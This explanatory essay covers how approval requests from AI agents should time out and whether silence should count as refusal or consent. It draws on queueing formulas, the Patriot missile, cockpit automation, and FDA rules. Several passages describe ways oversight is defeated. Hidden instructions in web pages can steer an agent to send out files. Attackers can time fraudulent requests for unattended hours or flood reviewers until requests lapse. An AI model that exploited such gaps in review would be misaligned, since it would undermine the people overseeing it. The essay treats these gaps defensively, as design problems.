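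Expiry reduces this problem by limiting how long a request can wait. With OpenClaw's 30-minute default, the request to delete the backup would have expired at 1:30, and the agent would have had to make a new one based on the state of the copies then. Expiry wouldn't have helped if the disk had failed at 1:10 and the reviewer had approved the request at 1:20, before it expired.

Timeouts also need to fit how often the agent runs. HiveMQ warns that if a timeout is longer than the interval between runs, requests from several runs can be open at once. An agent that checks a machine every five minutes and keeps requests open for an hour could have 12 pending proposals for the same alert threshold. If a reviewer approved them all, newest first, the machine would end up with the oldest threshold, proposed almost an hour earlier. Having each new proposal replace the previous one could prevent this.

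A fresh check just before the action runs can catch changes that expiry misses. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and the folder it will run in, and rejects the run if either changes after the request. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file, and refuses to run it if the file changes between approval and execution. If it can't identify exactly one file, it won't accept an approval for the command. This partly solves the problem with commands like "python3 setup.py", because a script swapped after approval won't run, but the reviewer may still not know what the approved script contains.

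These checks wouldn't have saved the backup. The file and the command to delete it were the same at 9:00 as at 1:00, but the condition of the other copies had changed. To catch that, the software would have to test the reason for the deletion as well as the command, for example by confirming that a newer copy can be restored before deleting the old one. Developers have to write a test like this for each kind of action, so these tests are most worthwhile for actions that nobody can undo.

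Permission can also change during the wait. Permit's gateway cancels a pending request if an administrator blocks the agent or the user's approval of the agent is revoked. The gateway can also require agents to register their identity, and by default a registration lasts 60 seconds. If a reviewer takes three minutes, the approved action still runs, but the agent's later calls fail until it registers again.

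When a person stops a run, the software should withdraw its open requests. Otherwise, as Joshi notes, a request may remain on the screen, and someone who clicks "allow" later will start an action from a job that has already ended. Joshi requires the harness to reject such late answers and tell the model that nobody refused the action. The paper lists a case in which the model read "denied, do not retry" when the user had only pressed stop. Joshi also recommends repeating the test 30 times with a request open to catch timing errors that appear only occasionally. Permit's gateway likewise cancels a request when the agent disconnects or ends its session.

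It is harder to decide what should happen to a pending request when the program closes. Joshi's test passes only if the request has expired when the program restarts, but the paper doesn't settle whether requests should survive a restart. The Claude Agent SDK's "defer" option is designed to let them survive. That suits a reviewer who needs until Monday to answer a request made on Friday, provided the software checks on Monday that the reasons for the request still hold.

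## Should silence count as refusal or as consent?

Whoever sets a timeout decides in advance how to handle requests they haven't seen. Refusing, going ahead, waiting and taking a fallback action can each be right, depending on what the requested action does and why the reviewer didn't answer.

### Refusing

In 1965, E. Glaser suggested that a computer system should deny access unless someone has given permission. By the mid-1970s, security engineers counted this among their standard design principles and called it fail-safe defaults.

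The main argument for treating silence as refusal is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a developer forgets to cover some kind of action when writing a system's rules. If the system acts only with explicit permission, it blocks an action that should have run, and the person who wanted that action complains. A system that acts unless a rule forbids it will instead allow an action that should have been blocked, and nobody may notice because nothing appears to be broken. Every large system has cases that its designers didn't think about, so it is better for those cases to fail visibly.

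An unanswered request should count as refused, since nobody has given a reason why the action should go ahead. Refusing it also makes an attacker's job harder. Someone who has tricked an agent into proposing a fraudulent payment must still get a person to approve it. If silence counts as consent, the attacker only has to make the request while everyone is asleep. And a refusal is usually easier to correct than an action, because the agent can ask again in the morning but can't bring back a deleted database.

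The argument is weaker when nobody would notice right away that an action was blocked, because a refusal can then be as hard to detect as an unwanted permission. If an agent asks on Tuesday to renew a website's security certificate and the request expires, the site keeps working until the old certificate runs out on Sunday. A refused backup can go unnoticed for months.

Refusing too much can also drive people to turn off the approval gate. The security engineers who adopted fail-safe defaults held that protection must be easy to use, or people will apply it wrongly. Joshi notes, from a single observation, that requests to approve harmless actions push people towards an agent's most permissive mode. Anthropic's figures on how many users bypass permission checks suggest this is common.

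### Going ahead unless someone objects

Default-allow makes the most sense for actions that are easy to undo. Suppose an agent wants to move 200 old files from a shared folder to an archive. It notifies the folder's owner, waits ten minutes and moves the files if the owner hasn't replied. If the owner objects later, putting them back takes a minute. If silence counted as refusal and the owner was in a meeting, the folder would stay cluttered and the agent would have to ask again the next day.

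This arrangement also saves attention, because the reviewer has to act only when something is wrong. The record may be more accurate too, because "nobody objected" describes what happened better than "approved" does when the reviewer clicked without reading.

The window for objecting can come before or after the action. A delay beforehand lets the reviewer prevent any effect, while an "undo" button afterwards lets them judge the result, which is often easier than predicting it from a command.

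All this assumes that the action is reversible in practice, which depends partly on how soon someone notices a mistake. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, it can be recovered only if somebody notices it is gone within that time. If an agent lowers a price by mistake, an employee can restore the old one in seconds, but the company still has to deal with the orders customers placed in between.

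Someone also has to decide which actions count as reversible, and an attacker may try to influence that decision. AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify an action's risk if the model has read the same untrusted content that the request was based on, because hidden instructions in that content could lead the model to label a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules. A model's assessment can be added, but the rules should check it again.

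### Waiting for a person

Automatic refusal and automatic consent both produce a decision that no person made. Joshi objects that a timeout ending in refusal "answers for the person". A company that sets up an approval gate wants somebody's judgment, and neither default supplies it. If a customer's refund request expires at 5 p.m. on Friday under a refusal default, the customer gets a refusal that no employee chose.

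If the system waits, the employee can still approve the refund, refuse it or ask the customer a question on Monday. The system can also refuse later if necessary, whereas one that has already refused may already have told the customer.

Until somebody answers, waiting has the same effect as refusing. If a supplier's discount ends at midnight, an agent that waits until morning for approval loses the discount even if the reviewer says yes. Waiting preserves the reviewer's choice only if the opportunity lasts longer than the delay. A long wait also makes it more likely that an approval will be based on outdated information.

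Escalating the request to a second person can shorten the delay, but that person needs the knowledge and authority to decide. An individual using an agent at home may have no such person.

### Taking a safe fallback

The argument for a fallback is that the agent can often do something between taking the requested action and doing nothing. It can move a file instead of deleting it, save an email as a draft, or install an update on one server out of twenty. These steps may achieve much of the request's purpose, and the reviewer can finish or reverse them later.

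Blocking the operation is enough when stopping is safe, but some jobs are dangerous to abandon halfway. If an agent has moved half of a customer database to a new system and nobody approves the next step, neither system may work for customers. The safe choice might then be to restore the old system, which is itself a substantial operation.

Someone has to approve a fallback in advance, because it runs when no approval arrives. Developers also have to write and test one for each kind of action. Because fallbacks run only occasionally, faults in them can go unnoticed until they're needed. Some also use up resources, such as storage when an agent moves files instead of deleting them.

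### The break-even point

Suppose a useful action is worth *v*, a harmful one costs *L*, and an unanswered request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Refusing gains nothing and loses nothing. Going ahead yields, on average,

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pL*

Going ahead is therefore better than refusing only if (1 − *p*)*v* is greater than *pL*, which means that

*p* < *v*/(*v* + *L*)

| Loss from a harmful action | Going ahead is better if the chance of harm is below |
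|---|---|
| 2*v* | 33% |
| 10*v* | 9.1% |
| 100*v* | 0.99% |
| 1,000*v* | 0.10% |
| 10,000*v* | 0.01% |

A file move belongs in the top row if undoing a mistaken one takes twice as much time as a correct one saves. A deletion that saves $20 of disk space but could destroy $20,000 of data has a threshold of about 0.1%.

It takes a lot of evidence to establish that a rate is below 0.1%. If investigators find no harm in *n* unanswered requests, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, so they would need to check about 3,000 requests and find no harm in any of them. The formula involving *L* works with averages, so a company that couldn't survive a particular loss should treat *L* as larger than the money involved.

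Refused work isn't always lost. If the agent can ask again, refusing costs only the delay, *d*, and gives a reviewer the chance to catch a harmful request later. Suppose that reviewer approves every useful request and refuses a share *h* of the harmful ones. Going ahead at once is then better only if

*p* < *d*/(*d* + *hL*)

If *L* = 1,000*v* and the delay loses a tenth of *v*, a reviewer who catches every harmful request lowers the threshold from 0.1% to 0.01%. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, lowers it to about 0.07%. The same formula applies to holding a request until a person answers, which is worth much less if that person doesn't read the request.

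The probability in these formulas is the chance that an unanswered request is harmful, which may differ from the chance for requests overall. Suppose 0.1% of all requests are harmful. A reviewer who answers the easy requests and puts off the puzzling ones might leave half of the harmful requests unanswered but only 10% of the harmless ones, so about 0.5% of the unanswered requests would be harmful. A reviewer who deals with anything alarming at once and lets routine requests lapse might leave only 2% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones unanswered, so about 0.02% of the unanswered requests would be harmful.

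If *L* = 1,000*v*, the company should refuse the requests that the procrastinator leaves unanswered but carry out those that the vigilant reviewer lets lapse. If it used the overall rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly conclude that the choice made almost no difference for either reviewer.

Requests made at night and on weekends also come from different jobs than those made in office hours, and they are the most likely to get no answer. Counting silence as consent may itself raise the rate, because it gives attackers a reason to wait until the office is empty. A rate the company measured under default-deny could therefore be too low.

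**When doing nothing causes damage.** Let *D* be the damage that follows if a useful action doesn't happen, on top of the lost *v*. The condition becomes

*p* < (*v* + *D*)/(*v* + *D* + *L*)

A security fix might save $20 of somebody's time but cost $20,000 if it is faulty and takes the website down. If there is no hurry, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the fix should wait for approval. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, leaving it open overnight might carry a 2% chance of a break-in that costs $500,000. The expected damage from waiting is then $10,000, which raises the threshold to 33%, so the company should install the fix without an answer even if one in four such fixes is faulty.

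A cheap fallback can be better than either refusing or going ahead. When the chance of harm is 0.1%, the deletion that saves $20 and risks $20,000 is worth roughly nothing on average. If moving the file to cheaper storage frees the same space for $2, it is worth $18 with no risk to the data. The gain is largest near the break-even point, where refusing and going ahead are worth about the same.

### A missile system with both defaults

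*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. The system needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

There is a serious argument for using the automatic mode against missiles. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for two kinds of Iraqi missile, and the crew has only the time left after the radar has detected and classified the target. According to the slides, failing to launch could mean thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would mean fewer than ten. If holding fire against a real missile led to 1,000 deaths and a wrong launch led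 to ten, launching would result in fewer expected deaths unless the chance that it was a mistake reached 99%.

Those are worst cases, however, and the 2003 Iraq war was quite different. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot units also fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, so two of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. The system had classified one aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radar, and the other, a US Navy F-18, as a ballistic missile.

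The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in a heavy missile attack but did not suit that war. According to Hawley, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where targets are more varied and harder to identify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it.

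After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired, so they left the automatic mode on but put the launchers on standby. No missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready, which turned the veto back into a form of consent. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

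The officer had consented without realising it. Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because it relied on hindsight and the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation for the launch. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get this authorisation, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the stricter rule would have done.

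Having people on duty didn't make the veto effective. Hawley quotes a general, Michael Vane, who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was also concerned about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. US policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having someone at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

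The default was only one cause of the deaths. The Defense Science Board also blamed an electronic system that identified friendly aircraft very badly, and weak links between Patriot units and other radars. With better identification, fewer friendly aircraft would have depended on a last-minute veto. The board recommended more operator control along with better identification and communication, since an operator who gets a wrong label and little other information may also approve the wrong target.

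### Pilots who agreed without understanding

Default-deny prevents harm only if the reviewer stays silent or refuses. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well people judge proposals that need their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. The aircraft's automation proposed goals and actions, and each scenario contained a conflict that gave the pilot a reason to intervene.

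*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more than the pilot expected, does less, or does the right task in a way the pilot didn't want.

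The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that pilots also did worse when they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. So simply making people more suspicious of automation might not have helped, since they also need to know what to look for.

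*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a later review, helps explain why people miss the extra actions. Olson describes how pilots tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect. In some aircraft, choosing a different runway makes the flight computer delete all the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots don't expect that, so they often don't check for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

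An agent can cause the same kind of surprise. Suppose it asks to move a website to another server, and the command also removes the firewall rules attached to the old one. A reviewer who expects a move will check that the new address is right and may never think about the firewall. Default-deny offers no protection once the reviewer clicks "approve". The reviewer can catch the problem only if the request lists every effect of the command, including side effects.

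Every scenario in the experiment contained a conflict, so the pilots weren't looking for something rare, and they were professionals dealing with familiar equipment. This suggests that an ordinary user might do worse with an agent's requests, although flying a descent leaves less time to think than most office work does.

A countdown to automatic refusal can make reviewers hurry, because useful work will stop if the timer reaches zero. Some will then approve a request before they understand it, when another five minutes would have been enough. A button to extend the time, visible from the start, would give them an option besides approving or refusing.

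### A driver who doesn't take over

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The first version allowed up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, for example near the end of a suitable road, it signals the driver to take over.

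The driver may have fallen asleep. Continuing as before would be dangerous if the system is reaching its limits, and switching off would leave nobody in control. The regulation therefore requires the warning to become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take control at any point.

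At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The car must therefore be able to drive itself safely for more than half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. A fallback would be useless if it needed a responsive driver or a sensor that had just failed. For severe faults, the regulation lets the car start the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver to respond.

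The manoeuvre minimises risk but doesn't remove it, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger. The regulation also requires the system to monitor whether the driver is in the seat, belted, and able to respond, so it can detect an unavailable driver without waiting for a timeout.

Agents seldom have a fallback as clear as slowing down and stopping, which suits most situations on a road. A half-finished payment run, for example, needs a different response from a half-finished software update. The regulation describes what a usable fallback requires, but it is a set of design rules and doesn't show how many accidents the manoeuvre prevents.

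### Thirty days to object

In the United States, silence counts as consent for trials of experimental drugs, even though a trial could kill someone. A company that wants to test such a drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 312.40 of the federal drug regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold.

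This arrangement differs from a five-minute countdown on an unattended screen because the FDA employs people to read the applications, and 30 days is long enough for specialists to study the evidence. If a reviewer reads every application, the company can take silence as some evidence that its application is safe. Suppose 1% of applications are dangerous and the agency stops 90% of those. Only about 0.1% of the applications it lets through are dangerous. If nobody had read them, the figure would still be 1%.

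Trials also have safeguards besides the FDA's review. An ethics board has to approve the trial, and participants normally have to consent. The FDA can impose a hold after the trial has begun, which limits how many people a bad trial harms, though it can't undo an injury. The deadline protects companies from a regulator that neither approves nor refuses.

The same regulations treat silence as refusal where the risks or doubts are greater. Once the FDA has imposed a hold, the company can't resume until the agency tells it that it can, even if the agency misses its own 30-day deadline for replying. Emergency research on patients who can't give consent needs written authorisation from the FDA before it starts. Selling a new drug also requires explicit approval.

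For agents, this suggests that a system can change its default when somebody raises a concern. A routine action might go ahead after an hour without an objection, but if a reviewer marks it as doubtful, it should wait for explicit approval. Otherwise the action could go ahead while the reviewer is still investigating.

### Choosing a default for each action

Reversibility determines *L* in the break-even formula. Going ahead without a reply suits actions that can be easily undone, provided someone will notice a mistake in time. If an action cannot be undone, the chance of harm has to be extremely small, and few companies have checked enough unanswered requests to know that it is.

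The right default also depends on whether the task can be stopped safely. Most office tasks can, so refusing or waiting does little harm. For a task that can't, the developer should prepare a fallback before the agent starts. If there is no fallback and delay would do serious damage, as with the exploited security flaw, going ahead may be the least bad choice.

The response window has to be long enough for a competent person to notice the request, understand it and answer. Lengthening it helps only while the opportunity lasts and the facts stay the same. A window that is ample for one request may be far too short when the person has forty to answer.

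Finally, a veto requires someone on duty who is paying attention and can tell a good action from a bad one. Joshi describes the risk of giving scheduled agents the most permissive settings when nobody is watching. An agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions could follow them with full access to the computer and the network. Blocking only the commands that an automatic check has marked as dangerous would reduce interruptions, but the agent could still follow the page's instructions to send files elsewhere.

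| Conditions | Suitable default |
|---|---|
| Undoing the action is hard, and stopping is safe | Refuse, and let the agent ask again |
| Undoing it is quick and cheap, and someone on duty has time to object | Go ahead after the window |
| The decision belongs to a particular person, and delay costs little | Wait, then check the facts again before acting |
| Stopping halfway is dangerous, or a cheap and harmless substitute exists | Take the prepared fallback |
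| Delay does more expected damage than a mistake, and no fallback exists | Go ahead, and alert someone at once |

The 40 overnight requests would need several of these defaults. The agent could move the three old backups to cheaper storage instead of deleting them. An urgent security update could go ahead, while ordinary updates and restarts waited until eight. The 25 clean-ups of temporary files are probably harmless enough to run, but a one-hour veto window wouldn't make them safer, because nobody is on duty to use it. The company could more simply allow them by rule and have the agent keep the deleted files for a week.

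## What happens when requests arrive faster than people can answer?

Even a careful reviewer who is at work all day can leave requests unanswered, because notifications come too late or there are more requests than the reviewer has time to judge. The timeout default then applies, so a rule chosen for rare absences can end up determining a large share of what an agent does.

### Two clocks

When a system sends notifications in batches, a request can expire before the reviewer hears about it. If notifications go out on the hour and requests expire after 30 minutes, every request made in the first half of the hour expires before the reviewer is notified. If requests arrive evenly, that is half of them. In general, if notifications go out every *N* minutes and evenly spread requests expire after a shorter time, *T*, the share that expires unseen is 1 − *T*/*N*.

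Either setting can be sensible alone. An hourly digest reduces interruptions, and 30 minutes is OpenClaw's default timeout. Combining them causes the problem, which is easy to do by accident if one person sets up the notifications and another sets the timeout.

Requests that are still open when the notification goes out have less than 30 minutes left. If 24 requests arrive in an hour, one every two and a half minutes, 12 are still open on the hour, with between 1 and 29 minutes remaining. A reviewer who begins immediately, spends two minutes on each and takes the oldest first can start on all 12 before they expire. If the screen lists the newest first and the reviewer follows that order, they review seven, and the other five expire before the reviewer reaches them.

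Starting the expiry clock when the notification goes out gives the reviewer the full 30 minutes for every request. But the agent may then wait up to 90 minutes for an answer, and a long wait increases the risk of a stale approval. A developer can combine the two clocks by giving the reviewer at least 30 minutes from the notification and requiring a fresh check of the facts if the request is more than an hour old.

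Documentation doesn't always make clear when a timeout starts. SafeAI's *Approval Workflows*, a guide to a toolkit that holds risky actions for review, gives requests an hour by default and 30 minutes in its example. It describes this as the time before an unresolved request expires, but doesn't specify when the countdown begins. A company that collected the example's Slack and email notifications into an hourly digest would need to know that starting point.

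### One timer for the batch, or one for each request

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 40 overnight requests needs 80 minutes. If the batch has a one-hour timer that starts when the reviewer arrives at eight, they can answer 30 requests before nine, and the remaining ten expire together. Under default-allow, those ten actions would run at once, perhaps while the reviewer was reading the first of them.

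Giving each request its own timer avoids this sudden cut-off only if the timers end at different times. If all 40 start at eight and have the same length, the result is the same as with one timer. The software could give urgent requests a short limit and let the backup deletions stay open all day. It could also set a batch's limit by its size, so that 40 requests get at least 80 minutes and a batch of five doesn't stay open longer than it needs to.

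A shared timer also works poorly when requests keep joining an open batch. If the timer runs from the first request, a request that joins a minute before the deadline gets only one minute of review. If it restarts with every new request, a ten-minute timer will never run out as long as something arrives every few minutes, and the oldest requests will wait indefinitely. Individual timers avoid both problems, but they make the list change while the reviewer is reading it.

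Whichever timer the developer chooses, each answer should take effect as soon as the reviewer gives it. Otherwise, a reviewer who has judged 30 of the 40 requests when time runs out could lose all 30 answers.

### A queue with one reviewer

A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can answer 30 an hour. If agents send 60 an hour all day, at least half must eventually expire, whatever the timeout. A longer timeout only delays the answers. If the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, those that get an answer have typically waited about eight minutes under a ten-minute limit and about 58 minutes under a one-hour limit.

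At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer has time to spare, but a queue still forms at times because requests bunch together and some take much longer than others. No request would have to wait if one arrived exactly every two and a half minutes and each took exactly two minutes to judge.

Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service*, studied queues in which each customer waits only a fixed time before leaving. Cosmetatos and Prastacos (1985), in *An approximate analysis of the D/M/1 queue with deterministic customer impatience*, restate Barrer's result for a single server. Let *a* be the number of requests that arrive per minute, *s* the number the reviewer can answer per minute, *w* the longest wait in minutes, and *u* = *a*/*s*. Then

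share that expires = *u*(1 − *u*) / (e^((*s* − *a*)*w*) − *u*²)

With 24 arrivals an hour, *a* is 0.4, *s* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.8. With a ten-minute limit, the share of requests that expire is 0.16/(2.718 − 0.64), or 7.7%. That is about one request in 13, even though the reviewer has enough time, on average, for all of them.

| Requests per hour | Expire with a 10-minute limit | Expire with a 30-minute limit | Average wait with no limit |
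|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | Under 0.01% | 1.3 minutes |
| 24 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 14.3% | 5.9% | Grows without end |
| 40 | 28.0% | 25.1% | Grows without end |
| 60 | 50.1% | 50.0% | Grows without end |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the reviewer answers requests in the order they arrive and never takes a break. The ten-minute limit covers only the wait before the review begins, and expired requests are never resubmitted. In Barrer's other case, where the limit covers the review as well, 10.4% expire at 24 requests an hour.

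Real agents are likely to do worse than the formula predicts because their requests bunch together more than it accounts for. One model turn can produce several requests, and a schedule can start dozens of jobs in the same minute.

A reviewer's speed and accuracy also vary. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models systems that pass difficult cases to people, assumes perfect human answers and leaves the effect of a growing backlog on accuracy to later research. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and finds that safety is highest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the cases it could send. This result comes from a simulation, not a test with people.

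*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, also treats approval requests as a queue. In its example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager and counts as refused if no answer comes. The share of requests that miss the deadline is a better measure than the average wait, which the paper recommends comparing with the time available. In the example with 24 requests an hour, the average wait without a limit is eight minutes, but 29% of requests would wait longer than ten. With the limit in place, only 7.7% expire, because each request that drops out shortens the wait for those behind it.

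### Refusals that create more requests

Under default-deny, an overloaded gate mostly blocks useful work, because most requests are harmless. The work still needs doing, so agents ask again. Drawing on experience with a business system of 85 tools, Pan and Hou (2026) write in *Agent-First Tool APIs* that models may retry a call after a timeout or an unclear result. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes the same feedback in office work generally, where AI produces drafts with little effort, people check them slowly, and failed results lead to repeat requests.

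Barrer's formula can give a rough estimate of how many requests retries add if they arrive as randomly as new requests do. With a ten-minute timeout and every expired request repeated, 24 new requests an hour become about 27 in total. The increase grows quickly near the reviewer's capacity, and 29 new requests an hour become about 41.

If a reviewer answers 30 requests an hour, the backlog keeps growing whenever new requests arrive faster than that. At 60 new requests an hour, 30 more jobs are left waiting every hour. After eight hours, 240 jobs are waiting, and if each resends its request every ten minutes, the reviewer receives 1,440 requests an hour from them while still answering 30.

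Merging repeated requests keeps the list shorter. By default, SafeAI combines identical requests that arrive within five minutes of each other. This catches an agent that repeats itself quickly, but not one that asks again after a 30-minute timeout or words the command slightly differently. Pan and Hou's system assigns a key to each action that changes data. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the system returns the earlier result instead of running the action twice. This prevents a duplicate payment, but the reviewer may still have to read a duplicate request.

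When a person refuses a request, the agent may propose something else, which also adds to the queue. In SARC's design, an agent makes a new plan after a refusal but ends the run after a timeout. Ending the run prevents repeated requests but leaves the agent's remaining work undone.

The people who run the system have several ways to relieve the queue, and the easiest ones weaken the check:

- **Extending the timeout.** At 24 requests an hour, going from 10 to 30 minutes cuts expiries from 7.7% to 0.8%. At 60 an hour it makes almost no difference, and the reviewer answers older requests.
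- **Reading faster.** A reviewer who spends one minute on each request instead of two can answer 60 an hour. Expiries at that rate of arrival fall from 50% to 8%, and nothing in the queue's statistics reveals whether the reviewer's judgment has got worse.
- **Granting standing permissions.** If a rule covers 40 of the 60 hourly requests, the reviewer is left with 20, of which fewer than 5% expire.

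A standing permission works immediately and has no drawback that anyone notices that day, which may help explain why about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had one for shell commands. But after the rush, the 40 actions an hour it covers still run without review, even when the reviewer is free to check them, unless somebody remembers to narrow the rule.

SARC suggests reducing requests by telling the agent the rules in advance, so that it doesn't propose actions that will need approval or fail. The paper claims that halving an agent's requests can help an overloaded queue more than adding staff, but its formula doesn't support this for waiting times. At 24 requests an hour, halving the requests cuts the average wait from 8 minutes to 1.3, while adding a second reviewer cuts it to 0.4. The better argument for fewer requests is that they save people's time without the expense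 of a second reviewer.

Requests also wait less when two reviewers share one list instead of keeping separate ones. If each reviewer gets 24 requests an hour, the average wait is eight minutes. Sharing all 48 cuts it to 3.6 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a queue. But each must then know enough to judge any of the requests.

### Silence as consent under load

When unanswered requests are approved automatically, overload causes no complaints, because requests leave the queue on time and the agents keep working without having to ask again. At 60 requests an hour, however, half of the actions run without review. If 1% of requests are harmful, six harmful ones arrive in a ten-hour day, and about three of them run unreviewed, however good the reviewer is.

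SARC objects that default-allow, which lets an action run if nobody answers in time, disables an approval rule exactly when the load is high. It argues that this is the opposite of the effective human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The practical objection holds even without that reading of the law. A manager who sees a short queue and few delays could conclude that the team is coping. To check, they would need to count how many actions ran because time expired.

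The share of requests that expire also affects whether default-allow is worth its risk. The break-even calculation gives the threshold for a single unanswered request, but the queue determines how many requests fall above or below it. A company might accept default-allow expecting one request in a hundred to go unanswered, then add agents until half do. Attackers can also flood human reviewers with requests, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* lists among the known problems.

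One remedy is to use default-allow only while the reviewer is keeping up, for example by letting an unanswered action go ahead after ten minutes. If more than a few per cent of requests are expiring, silence no longer suggests that anyone has looked and found nothing wrong, so the system could switch to holding or refusing unanswered actions.

### Work that waits without a limit

If requests never expire, the same overload of 60 requests an hour leaves 240 waiting after an eight-hour day. Clearing them would take another eight hours even if no more arrived, so the last approvals would be based on information that was many hours old.

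Agents that stop while they wait limit the backlog, since each can have only one request open. In a hypothetical company, 20 agents each work for 20 minutes between requests, and a reviewer can answer 30 requests an hour. If each agent had its own reviewer, they would together send about 55 requests an hour. With one reviewer for all 20, each agent gets an answer every 40 minutes and spends half its time stopped. The queue stays at about ten requests, so the company gets the work of ten agents while paying for 20.

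Pan and Hou's system avoids this idleness by letting an agent work on other tasks while a request is pending. The agent can then make more requests before anyone has answered the first, so waiting no longer limits the backlog. A developer who uses this approach needs another limit, such as a maximum number of open requests per agent.

Neglected work may also lead to more requests. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, a 2026 simulation, carries unanswered requests for human help over from one work period to the next. In the model, agents ask for help more often as technical debt (shortcuts and unrepaired flaws in the code) accumulates. A team that falls behind on repairs would therefore face more questions just when it had less time for them. The simulation assumes this link between technical debt and requests rather than demonstrating it, but the assumption is plausible for any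 system whose faults make its agents' tasks harder.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers on robots asked this question long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". It depends on the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, *n*, and the time the person must spend on it before it can work alone again, *i*:

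fan-out = (*n* + *i*)/*i*

An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs a two-minute review has a fan-out of 22/2, or 11. In theory, one person reviewing without a pause could keep 11 such agents busy, which is why 20 of them spent so much time waiting.

Fan-out falls quickly if each review takes longer. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and express that as an instruction. Choosing and understanding get harder as the number of robots grows. They suspect that the effort of regaining context limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If a reviewer needs two extra minutes to recall what an agent was doing, fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

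Making agents more independent doesn't always help either. An agent that worked for an hour but then needed 30 minutes of review would have a fan-out of only three.

The basic formula also assumes that the person notices immediately when a robot needs help and is free to give it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting, *d*, which changes the formula to

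fan-out = *n*/(*i* + *d*) + 1

They measured these waits with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two 30-minute sessions. Once a participant turned to an aircraft, solving its problem took 82 seconds on average. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the participant was busy with another aircraft, but 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed the problem. Waits due to unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

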